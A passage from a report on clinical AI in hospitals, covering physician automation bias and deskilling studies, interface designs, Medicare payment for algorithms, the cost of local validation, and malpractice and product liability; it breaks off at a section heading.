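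Later work on explanations is more mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, including 53 on explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. In 38 of those 53, features such as heatmaps or confidence scores improved accuracy or made the output easier to interpret. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led people to infer more certainty than the AI's output justified. A few studies found both. The studies used many kinds of task and measure, so these counts do not show how large either effect is.

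Written explanations are particularly risky because they can persuade even when they are wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

These results weaken the case for choosing a readable model over a black box, because the explanations did not reliably help clinicians tell good advice from bad. But most of the explanations were added to black-box models, so the experiments are weaker evidence about a model with five familiar factors that a clinician can check one by one.

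### Can trained physicians resist wrong advice?

The most direct evidence comes from a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary reference sources.

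For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in graded the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used it.

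The average understates the drop in accuracy in the flawed cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians caught many but not all of the mistakes. They put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases, compared with about 90% when the advice was sound, a drop of about 28 percentage points.

Three errors in six cases is also a much higher rate than a hospital would tolerate. If an AI gave bad advice in 5% of cases and physicians were just as vulnerable to it, their average score would fall by only about 1.4 points, which a useful tool could easily make up for. But physicians who rarely see an error may be worse at noticing one, and a small drop in the average can still mean a wrong diagnosis for some patients.

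Twenty hours of training did not remove automation bias in the trial. The trial cannot show whether training reduced the bias, because it had no untrained group. Another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also had no untrained group. Its researchers trained 60 physicians, then randomly assigned them to use either a language model and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%.

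In an earlier American trial, reported by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians used either GPT-4 or conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Comparing the two trials can't show whether training made the Pakistani physicians better at using AI. Their colleagues without AI scored 42.6%, far below the 74% in the American trial, so they had much more room to improve. The trials also took place in different countries, with different physicians. Isolating the effect of training would require a trial that randomly assigns physicians to training or no training and gives both groups the same tool.

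In the second Pakistani trial, trained physicians also seem to have relied on the language model too little. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who were using it. This gap may be smaller at the bedside, where physicians can examine the patient and the model cannot. Together, the two trials suggest that trained physicians accept some bad advice and ignore some good advice.

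Results from a working clinic are less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. The researchers found no systematic difference between specialists' notes with and without the chatbot, which they took as evidence that the specialists had not simply adopted its assessments. But the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's output, so the trial could not measure how specialists would have handled bad advice.

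### Changing the interface or the workflow

After training, clinicians have to remember a general warning when it applies, but an interface can show them a specific one at that moment. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a warning with 72 physicians who had been trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

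The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had already had AI training, so the interface produced a benefit that the training had not. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and the trial cannot show which part of the display was responsible. The traffic light added the opinions of three other models, so it did more than remind clinicians to be careful. It would be much less useful, and perhaps harmful, if all of those models made the same mistake and the light showed green for a wrong recommendation.

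Another interface change is selective prediction, in which an algorithm withholds its output when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this also increases false negatives, meaning that people miss more cases. Clinicians may take a missing output as reassurance, so hospitals that use this feature should make the display state clearly that the algorithm has not made a prediction.

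The wording of an algorithm's output can also affect clinicians' decisions. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* cites evidence that telling clinicians what to do biases their decisions more than giving them descriptive information. Its researchers therefore showed physicians predicted outcomes instead of treatment recommendations. For example, a nurse who is told that a patient has a 30% risk of sepsis has more left to decide than one who is told to start the sepsis protocol.

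Design may affect under-reliance more than over-reliance. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared two versions of one language model. Only the agentic version used tools in a way that physicians could verify. Physicians trusted incorrect outputs at similar rates, 23.9% with the agentic version and 27.4% with the other. But they distrusted correct outputs at a rate of 4.6% with the agentic version and 52.9% with the other. The last two rates are imprecise because they rest on only 5 and 37 cases, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Being able to check the software's work seems to have made physicians more willing to accept correct advice without making them much better at catching incorrect advice.

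Hospitals can also ask clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a problem through before they get an answer. Recording a judgement first should stop the AI's suggestion from shaping the clinician's first impression, although the clinician may still abandon a correct judgement after seeing the suggestion.

Evidence for having the clinician go first is limited. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, and the collaborative workflow did not outperform the AI alone. This result supports using AI in either order, but not requiring the clinician to go first every time.

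A better reason to record the first judgement is that it lets a hospital see what the AI changed. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had physicians answer first and reconsider after advice from GPT-4. A hospital that keeps both answers can count how often clinicians moved from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If it keeps only the final decision, it cannot tell whether a clinician reached the software's answer independently or switched to it after seeing the advice.

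Recording a judgement first suits scans and diagnostic consultations, but not alerts about patients whom nobody has assessed yet, because such an alert is meant to start an assessment. In that case the software could prompt the nurse to examine the patient, then show the risk score only after she has entered her findings. The extra step takes time, so a hospital should try it on one ward before requiring it everywhere.

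On this evidence, training alone does not correct over-reliance or under-reliance, although clinicians still need it to understand the tool. A hospital that has already taught the basics will probably gain more from improving the display and recording clinicians' first judgements than from more general AI teaching. That conclusion rests mainly on small trials with written cases, and neither approach has much evidence from routine care. Strong and colleagues found that researchers have usually measured short-term task performance and seldom patient outcomes.

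### Does reliance erode unaided skill?

Deskilling occurs when clinicians who rely on a tool become less able to work without it. It develops more slowly than automation bias, and a hospital may not notice it until the tool fails. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

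*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and remained significantly lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

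Omer Ahmad, a doctor at University College London who was not involved in the study, called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", according to the science news service Scimex. But the study was observational, and several other things also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether busier doctors had hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considered the missing times important and thought that differences between the two groups of patients had probably affected the result despite the adjustments.

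Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 22.4% of those without AI in the same months and 28.4% before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills AI had already weakened. But the low rate with AI also fits a simpler explanation, that something about the patients or the workload reduced detection in every examination. The study cannot separate the two explanations. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

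Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. It counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of confirmed adenomas. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Doctors | Sign of quality, without AI | Before AI | After AI |
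|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. The inexperienced doctors did better while using the AI, reaching 39.5%, but after adjustment they kept no clear benefit once it was removed. The results do not completely rule out deskilling. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, and the measure would not show whether a doctor had started to overlook very small adenomas. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

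*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high rates improved. A letter in reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. That is possible, but the study did not assign patients to rooms at random, so the rooms without AI may have received more patients with cancer.

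The evidence is therefore a better reason to monitor for deskilling than to assume that it happens. Most of the evidence concerns experienced doctors over a few months or years, and the Polish doctors still worked without AI in almost half of their later examinations. Little of it applies to hospitals that leave AI on permanently, or to trainees who never learn to work without it. The worry for trainees is that they will not develop the skill at all. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that doctors in training may stop listing possible diagnoses themselves if they use a chatbot just to get answers.

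In a reply to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that some loss of practice is acceptable because clinicians can focus on other parts of a task when a tool reliably takes over one part. They saw a danger only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. They proposed regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

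This is sensible, but the audits need many examinations. To estimate a detection rate of about 28% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 310 unaided examinations. Few doctors will do that many in a year with the AI off, so most hospitals will have to audit whole departments or use test cases for individuals. Practising with the AI off might also deprive some patients of a benefit. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without, but her own hospital found no significant difference when it tried one of these tools. Unaided sessions are easy to justify when the benefit is that uncertain, but simulation is a safer way to practise if the tool clearly helps.

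### Who teaches clinicians

Responsibility for this teaching is divided, which may help explain why many physicians in the American Medical Association's survey had received none. Medical schools are best placed to teach general habits, such as asking how often a tool is wrong and forming one's own view before consulting it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. An exercise like this lets students see the mistakes they make with AI before they are responsible for patients.

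Specialty societies can set standards for a particular task. Pedersen and colleagues note that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for the safe use of AI in endoscopy. However, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who also replied to the Polish study, warned that there is little evidence behind the guidance societies are now developing. They wanted trainees to have periodic sessions without AI and structured assessments of competence.

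Developers know their product's inputs, its intended use and what changed in the latest version, so they should teach those. They also have an interest in making clinicians confident, so hospitals should not let them choose all the practice cases. The hospital must teach the rest, because only it has local results and decides who responds to an alert. It can also coach staff after installation, as Penda Health did. In Europe, the AI Act makes AI literacy a legal duty.

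A certificate of attendance is a poor measure of whether training has worked. The physicians in Qazi's trial had all completed 20 hours of training, and the wrong advice still misled them. A more useful competence standard would test clinicians on cases where the tool is right, where it is wrong and where it is switched off, with a minimum score for each. Specialty societies could write the cases, since a small hospital will rarely have enough of its own, and each hospital could add a few that show how the tool has failed on its patients.

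## How do payment and cost shape adoption and checking?

A hospital has to pay for an algorithm, for testing it and for the staff who respond to its output. Whether the hospital recovers that money depends largely on how insurers pay it. Some payment arrangements reward a hospital for using an algorithm, some reward it for avoiding the cost of care, and few directly reward it for testing whether the algorithm works.

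### Three kinds of contract

Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays separately for each visit, test or procedure. Medicare, the American federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, instead makes a single payment per case for most hospital stays. It bases this single payment on the patient's diagnosis and severity of illness, subject to certain adjustments, as *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule* explains. In a shared-savings contract, an insurer sets a spending target for a group of patients and gives the providers part of any savings below it. The providers usually still bill for each service.

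Suppose a hospital uses an algorithm that costs $100,000 a year and prevents 30 complications. Each complication would have cost the hospital $8,000 to treat, and a fee-for-service insurer would have paid the hospital $9,000. The shared-savings contract in the table gives the hospital half of the insurer's saving.

| Contract | Change in hospital's income | Treatment cost avoided | Cost of algorithm | Net result |
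|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | −$270,000 | $240,000 | −$100,000 | −$130,000 |
| Fixed payment per admission | $0 | $240,000 | −$100,000 | +$140,000 |
| Fixed payment that rises by $5,000 with a complication | −$150,000 | $240,000 | −$100,000 | −$10,000 |
| Shared savings | −$135,000 | $240,000 | −$100,000 | +$5,000 |

Patients benefit equally in every row, but the hospital clearly profits in only one. The third row matters because Medicare's rates rise with severity. If a complication moves the patient into a higher-paying category, preventing it also costs the hospital some income.

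The contract also affects how much a hospital gains from checking the algorithm. If a false alert leads to a test that an insurer pays for, a fee-for-service hospital may earn money from the mistake. Under a fixed payment, the hospital bears the cost of the test, so it has a reason to count false alerts and raise the alert threshold if there are too many. It has less financial reason to look for missed patients whose illness becomes obvious only after they go home. Under shared savings, the cost of treating those patients later can affect what the hospital earns, but an insurer that rewards lower spending also has to measure quality, because a hospital can spend less by giving too little care.

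A measure of readmissions within 30 days of a sepsis stay will affect hospitals' Medicare payments from fiscal year 2030, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS finalizes 2.3% hospital pay bump, mandatory joint replacement model*. A good sepsis alert might then help a hospital financially by reducing readmissions. But the measure does not assess the alert, and readmissions also depend on many other things, including the care available at home.

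Another difficulty with shared-savings contracts is that a successful provider may get a lower spending target next time. Medicare softens this by giving provider groups credit for some of their earlier savings. The 2027 rules raise that credit from 50% to 75%, according to Frieden in *Physician Groups Give Mixed Reviews on Medicare Fee Schedule Final Rule*. In simplified terms, a group that had saved $200,000 a year would get $150,000 of it added back to its target instead of $100,000. The larger credit makes it easier to justify an algorithm whose savings take several years to cover its cost.

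### What Medicare pays for algorithms

The clearest American example of payment for each use is autonomous retinal screening, in which software checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic disease and returns a result without a doctor reading the images. It has had its own billing code, 92229, since 2021. Medicare's first national rate for the code, for 2022, was about $45 for a test in a doctor's office. The rate changes every year. Frieden reports that the multiplier used to calculate all physician fees falls by 2.31% in 2027, or by 1.83% for physicians in certain alternative payment schemes.

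A small fee per test favours busy clinics. Suppose the camera and software cost a clinic $18,000 a year, and each test takes another $15 in staff time and supplies. If the fee is $45, each test leaves $30 towards the fixed cost, so the clinic needs 600 tests a year to break even. A clinic that does 300 loses $9,000, while one that does 1,200 makes $18,000. The fee is the same for the smaller clinic, even though it may serve patients who have no eye specialist nearby and so have the most to gain from the test.

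Medicare covers most hospital stroke care through the fixed payment, which includes no separate amount for stroke-detection software, but it can make a new technology add-on payment for a product that is new and expensive. The add-on covers at most 65% of the product's cost, and only when the case costs more than the usual payment. From October 2020, Medicare offered up to $1,040 a case for Viz LVO, which looks for blocked arteries on brain scans and alerts specialists. Such add-ons last only two or three years, and this one has ended, so hospitals that still use the software have to pay for it out of the fixed payment or other income.

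The add-on payment for new products continues, but developers will find it harder to get. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, had an easier route for devices that the FDA had designated as breakthroughs. Holland & Knight's *CMS Releases Fiscal Year 2027 IPPS And LTCH Final Rule* (2026) reports that this route closes with applications for fiscal year 2028. Of the 19 technologies of all kinds that CMS newly approved for 2027, 16 came through it. National Law Review's *CMS releases FY 2027 IPPS final rule* (2026) adds that CMS is repealing the matching route for outpatient payments, so every applicant will have to meet all three criteria: the product is new, existing payments are inadequate for it, and it substantially improves care.

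The third criterion gives developers a financial reason to produce better evidence. But it does not require each hospital to test the product on its own patients, and a developer that can't afford a large study may never apply. CMS still expects to spend more on add-ons. Becker's Hospital Review puts the increase for fiscal year 2027 at about $779 million, which covers all new technologies, not just software.

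In July 2026, CMS proposed a broader policy for outpatient care that would put algorithm-driven software into a category called Software as a Medical Service. Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* describes this as software that analyses patient data to produce a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation, which covers much clinical decision support. The category would contain 36 billing codes. CMS already pays separately for 21 of them and would move those into temporary payment groups at close to their 2026 rates, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a consultant's blog. The blog calls the arrangement a "holding pen" because CMS has not yet chosen a long-term method of setting prices.

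The proposal would also give the software its own label on claims, O1, so CMS could pay for it separately and track its use, according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*. Software that analyses laboratory tests would move out of the laboratory fee schedule. McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways* describes a matching proposal for algorithm-only laboratory services under the physician fee schedule.

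Separate payment for each use would make it easier for hospitals to buy software, but rates close to those of 2026 would not depend on whether an algorithm helps patients. CMS released its final outpatient rule on 4 November 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hospitals should check each code's status and rate in that rule before budgeting from the July proposal.

The same final rule changes the finances of imaging departments, where hospitals use many algorithms. National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* (2026) reports that some off-campus hospital departments will be paid lower physician fee schedule rates for some scans without contrast dye, though rural sole community hospitals are exempt. Lower scan income leaves less money for software, but it could also make departments more interested in software that lets radiologists read more scans per day.

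CMS's clinical AI roadmap, released in November 2026, sets a longer-term direction. ExecutiveGov's *CMS Unveils Clinical Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* reports that the agency intends to explore payments that reward better outcomes and lower costs rather than more services. It also wants transparent performance reporting, patient consent and continuous monitoring as providers adopt the technology in stages. The roadmap points to ACCESS, a payment model that ties some payments for technology-supported care of chronic conditions to results. Bettelheim (2026) observed in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* that guaranteed reimbursement could change how providers deliver care and encourage them to adopt AI devices. However, the roadmap is a strategy, and hospitals cannot yet bill for most of what it describes.

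### What insurance claims can show

Providers have a strong reason to file insurance claims, but a claim shows which algorithm they used only if that algorithm has its own billing code. Claims therefore record autonomous retinal screening when a clinic bills for it, but miss a sepsis alert built into the records system, even if the alert scores every patient every 15 minutes. As a result, counting claims will overstate how much imaging and screening tools dominate.

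Billing for some imaging software seems to be growing. Radiologist Lauren Nicola said in a podcast that algorithms producing measurements from scans were making progress in getting Medicare outpatient payments, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Where We Are Seeing Traction with AI Reimbursement for Quantitative Algorithms* (2026). This is one specialist's observation, with no count of hospitals or patients.

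The proposed O1 label would let researchers find every separately paid use of the 36 codes without working out which codes involve software. They could then compare rural and city hospitals, or see whether use rises when the payment rate does. But claims would still not record whether the output was right or whether the clinician followed it. A hospital would have to link each claim to the algorithm's version, its output and what happened to the patient.

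### Who pays for checking

In an invented example, local validation costs the small hospital with 2,000 admissions a year $100,000. From a year of results, the hospital reviews the records of all 228 flagged patients and 572 unflagged ones. Two clinicians each spend 15 minutes on every record, which takes 400 hours in total, and a third spends 20 hours settling disagreements. At $150 an hour, the clinicians' time costs $63,000. Technical staff spend another 370 hours connecting the software, fixing faults and analysing the results, which costs $37,000 at $100 an hour.

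Even then, the hospital has only about 40 ill patients, so its estimate of sensitivity would have a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points. If each major update required repeating a third of the work, one update a year would add about $33,000 to annual costs. A hospital with 20,000 admissions could spend about the same on its review and spread the cost over ten times as many patients.

The hospital normally bears these costs. A fixed payment per admission doesn't increase if the hospital validates its software, and a fee for each use goes first towards the developer's charge. The developer may pay for its own studies, but it has little reason to pay for a test at one small hospital when the result might lose it the sale. Now that ONC has removed the model cards, hospitals may also have to pay lawyers to obtain information that developers used to supply.

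Small hospitals are poorly placed to absorb these costs. Becker's Hospital Review reports that two kinds of extra Medicare payment for small and rural hospitals will lapse on 31 December 2026 unless Congress extends them. Continuing them through fiscal year 2027 would be worth about $300 million. Joanna Hiatt Kim of the American Hospital Association, commenting on a different programme that makes hospitals responsible for the cost of joint replacements, said that some hospitals lack the scale or money for the necessary investment. She also doubted that hospitals with few cases could tell whether their changes had worked, according to EIN Presswire's *CMS issues hospital inpatient payment final rule for FY 2027*. The association represents hospitals and was asking for easier terms, but it is harder to distinguish a real improvement from chance when there are few cases.

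Checking an algorithm can still save a hospital money. The hospital may reject a bad product before signing a long contract, choose a threshold that wastes less of its nurses' time, or avoid a malpractice claim. But it pays for the checking now, while the savings are uncertain and come later, and some of them go to patients and insurers.

### Why hospitals may not pay for a test they all need

Suppose validating an algorithm costs $100,000 and would save each of ten hospitals $60,000. A hospital that pays alone loses $40,000, so none of them does it. If all ten split the cost, each pays $10,000 and gains $50,000, for a total gain of $500,000. The arrangement doesn't depend on altruism because every hospital benefits.

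Hospitals may still fail to share the cost of checking an algorithm, because each has a reason to wait for others to pay and then use the results for free. Two hospitals could split the cost and still gain $10,000 each, but either would gain more if two other hospitals paid first. Withholding the results from non-members would make hospitals more willing to join, but it would also deprive patients at other hospitals of the benefit.

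A result from one hospital applies only partly to the other nine, although the example so far assumes it is equally useful there. A shared test can show that the developer trained the software on the wrong outcome or that the software fails when laboratory results arrive late, but not how many alerts a particular hospital's nurses will get or whether the predicted risks fit that hospital's patients.

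Suppose the test takes place at one hospital, which gets the full $60,000 benefit, and each of the other nine gets half. The total benefit is then $330,000, still well above the test's $100,000 cost. If each of the other nine spends $15,000 on a short local check and recovers $20,000 of the lost benefit, it gets $50,000 in benefits for $25,000 in costs, including its $10,000 share of the main test.

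Ten hospitals that split the cost equally each gain if the shared result is worth more than a sixth of the $60,000 to them. A result from a leading academic centre may not be worth that much to a rural hospital, so the group would do better to share a test run at several ordinary hospitals.

### What insurers could do

Insurers could pay for an algorithm only if the hospital monitors it. The hospital might have to report the software version, the number of alerts and the share that were right, and would lose the payment if it stopped reporting. CMS already sets comparable conditions on payment for remote patient monitoring, which is a service and not an AI tool. According to National Law Review's *CMS Finalizes Remote Monitoring Guardrails for 2027*, the billing practitioner must start the monitoring in a face-to-face or telehealth visit from 2027, and the clinical staff who provide it must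 be direct employees of the practitioner or the practice from 2029. CMS introduced these limits because of concerns about billing integrity, but gave practices two more years to meet the staffing rule than it had proposed.

Conditions of this kind can easily become a formality. Price argued that insurers, like providers, lack the information to judge an algorithm, so they might check that a report had arrived without knowing whether it was any good. Reporting also has a fixed cost. If that is $20,000 a year, a hospital that uses the algorithm 200 times a year pays $100 per use, and one that uses it 5,000 times pays $4. Exempting small hospitals would spare them the expense, but nobody would then monitor the algorithm where patients are most likely to differ from those it was developed on. It would be better for the insurer to pay small hospitals a flat sum for reporting.

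Another option is coverage with evidence collection, in which an insurer pays for a promising algorithm while providers gather data on patients' results. This suits a tool with good accuracy figures but no proof that it helps patients. It could also lead to overuse, because more hospitals will adopt a product once an insurer pays for it, and the insurer may find it hard to stop paying if the results are disappointing. Without a comparison group, a register of treated patients would not show whether the algorithm helps. The insurer should therefore choose the comparison and the end date before the first payment. It could also pay for hospitals to start at different times, so that later starters can serve as the comparison.

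Insurers could also pay for shared validation directly. They would gain from avoided complications across many hospitals, so they have a reason to fund work that no single hospital will. Independent laboratories could run the tests. The main objections are that results from one hospital don't transfer perfectly to another and that an update to the algorithm may make them obsolete, so the funding would have to cover repeat tests and a short check at each hospital. An insurer might also favour algorithms that save it money over those that help patients but cost more, which is a good reason to publish the methods and results.

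Finally, insurers could pay clinicians for the time they spend reviewing an algorithm's output. Clinicians now have to fit this work around their other duties, and those who have no time to question an alert may accept or ignore it. But a fee for each review would reward unnecessary alerts. At the invented hospital with 135 alerts, a fee of $20 would bring in $2,700, of which $1,900 would come from false alerts. If the hospital lowered the threshold and caught two more ill patients but also produced 95 more false alerts, its fees would rise to $4,640.

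Paying for a set number of hours avoids that incentive. The hours also need not be expensive for a small hospital. Reviewing its 228 alerts a year at ten minutes each would take 38 hours, far less than the 420 clinician hours in the validation budget. An insurer could pay for those hours on condition that the hospital records clinicians' decisions and later checks a sample of them against patients' outcomes.

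## Who is liable when a patient is harmed?

Liability rules determine who bears the cost when an algorithm contributes to a patient's injury. In the United States, these rules come mostly from state courts and differ from state to state.

In most states, providers are currently liable if something goes wrong when they use an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, who is quoted in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). He also described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control and be responsible for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

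### Claims against clinicians, hospitals and developers

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence has to prove that the treatment fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. A bad result is not enough, since competent treatment sometimes fails. Both sides usually call other clinicians as expert witnesses to tell the jury what a competent colleague would have done. A doctor who gave a harmful dose that software recommended has to show that a competent doctor would have given the same dose or would have relied on the software in the same circumstances, because the recommendation alone is not a defense.

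A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees, but many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, which makes it harder to hold the hospital liable for their negligence. In many states a hospital also has its own duty to choose and maintain equipment carefully, set safe policies and supervise care. It might breach that duty by installing a sepsis alert without asking whether anyone had tested it elsewhere, or by ignoring nurses who report that the alert keeps missing patients with sepsis.

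Under Price's procedural evaluation, a hospital's duty would include checking the developer's expertise and the tool's external validation. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* describes a broader proposal, the Pillay Framework, which would also make health systems responsible for local validation, cybersecurity, training and fitting the tool into clinical work.

Testing an algorithm creates evidence that a patient's lawyer may use. If a silent trial shows that an alert misses 40% of cases and the hospital installs it anyway, the report could badly damage the hospital's defence. Many states keep some internal quality reviews out of court, but the protection varies. Skipping the test is also risky, because the lawyer can then argue that the hospital was negligent not to test.

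Claims against developers usually rely on product liability, the law on injuries from defective products. The patient may argue that the design was unsafe or that the developer gave too little warning of the software's limits. Courts developed this law mainly for physical goods and have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A developer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient. Federal law blocks many state claims over devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. It usually allows more claims over devices that the FDA cleared because they resembled products already on sale.

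The end of the federal model-card rules could help or hurt patients who bring these claims. A developer that disclosed a weakness on a model card could argue that it had warned the hospital. If developers disclose less, they will find that defence harder to use, but patients will also have fewer documents showing what the developers knew.

### Why fault and causation are hard to prove

An expert witness can often say that a black-box recommendation was wrong but not explain why. That makes it hard to judge whether the doctor should have noticed the error or the developer should have prevented it.

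Design claims are also difficult for patients because many states require them to show that a safer design was feasible. An expert might retrain the model and find that the new version flags the injured patient. But the new version may miss other patients whom the original flagged, so this result does not show that it is safer overall. The expert would have to compare both versions on many patients, which takes money and access to the developer's data.

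A patient who proves that someone made a mistake must also prove that the mistake probably caused the injury. Suppose an alert fails to flag a patient with sepsis, who gets treatment late and dies. If 30 in 100 such patients die after late treatment and 20 in 100 die after early treatment, the delay accounts for 10 of the 30 deaths. The chance that early treatment would have saved this patient is therefore about one in three, which falls short of the usual test of "more likely than not". Only some states let families recover damages for the lost chance of survival.

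A claim that the hospital failed to validate its software has the same problem. If a patient at a small hospital was harmed in the third month, the hospital could argue that even a careful test would not yet have covered enough cases to reveal the fault. That argument is much weaker if a committee could have found the fault by asking a simple question, such as what outcome the developer trained the software to predict.

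Lawyers also need to know which version of the software was running and what the clinician saw on the screen. Becker's Hospital Review lists version histories, time-stamped logs and indicators of uncertainty among the minimum records, and argues that without them neither an internal review nor a court can determine causation. A hospital should save these records as soon as it learns of a serious injury, because the developer may update the software before anyone files a claim.

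### Eight cases for the clinician

Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen (2019) sorted the situations a clinician may face into eight cases, based on whether the algorithm's advice matches the standard of care, whether it is correct for the patient, and whether the clinician follows it. The table applies the ordinary negligence rule to each case. It assumes that only the wrong treatment can harm the patient, and that a clinician who rejects standard advice departs from standard care.

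| Algorithm's advice | Correct for this patient? | Clinician's response | Patient | Clinician probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | Unharmed | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Harmed | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Harmed | No |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | Unharmed | No |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Follows | Unharmed | No |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Rejects | Harmed | No |
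| Non-standard care | No | Follows | Harmed | Yes |
| Non-standard care | No | Rejects | Unharmed | No |

The clinician faces liability in only two of the eight cases, and in both she departed from standard care and the patient was harmed. If she gives standard care that turns out to be wrong for the patient, she is probably not liable, whatever the algorithm recommended.

This gives clinicians a legal reason to use an algorithm only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Suppose an algorithm recommends an unusual dose of a cancer drug for 100 patients, and it is the right dose for 80 of them. A doctor who always follows the advice helps 80 patients and harms 20, and any of those 20 might have a claim. A doctor who always gives the usual dose spares those 20 but gives the wrong treatment to the other 80, none of whom would have a good claim.

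Even if the algorithm were right for 99 of the 100 patients, following it would expose the doctor to one possible claim, while ignoring it would expose her to none. Yet the main reason to buy such an algorithm is that it can sometimes improve on usual practice.

Doctors will probably act on this incentive less than the table suggests. Most want to help their patients, and many injured patients never sue. Some states also accept a treatment that a respectable minority of doctors would have chosen, which gives doctors more room to follow unusual advice. Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that Price and his co-authors urged physicians to learn when an algorithm applies and how much confidence to have in it. A doctor who can explain why she trusted the tool for a particular patient has a better defence than one who followed it automatically.

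### How a rejected alert looks in court

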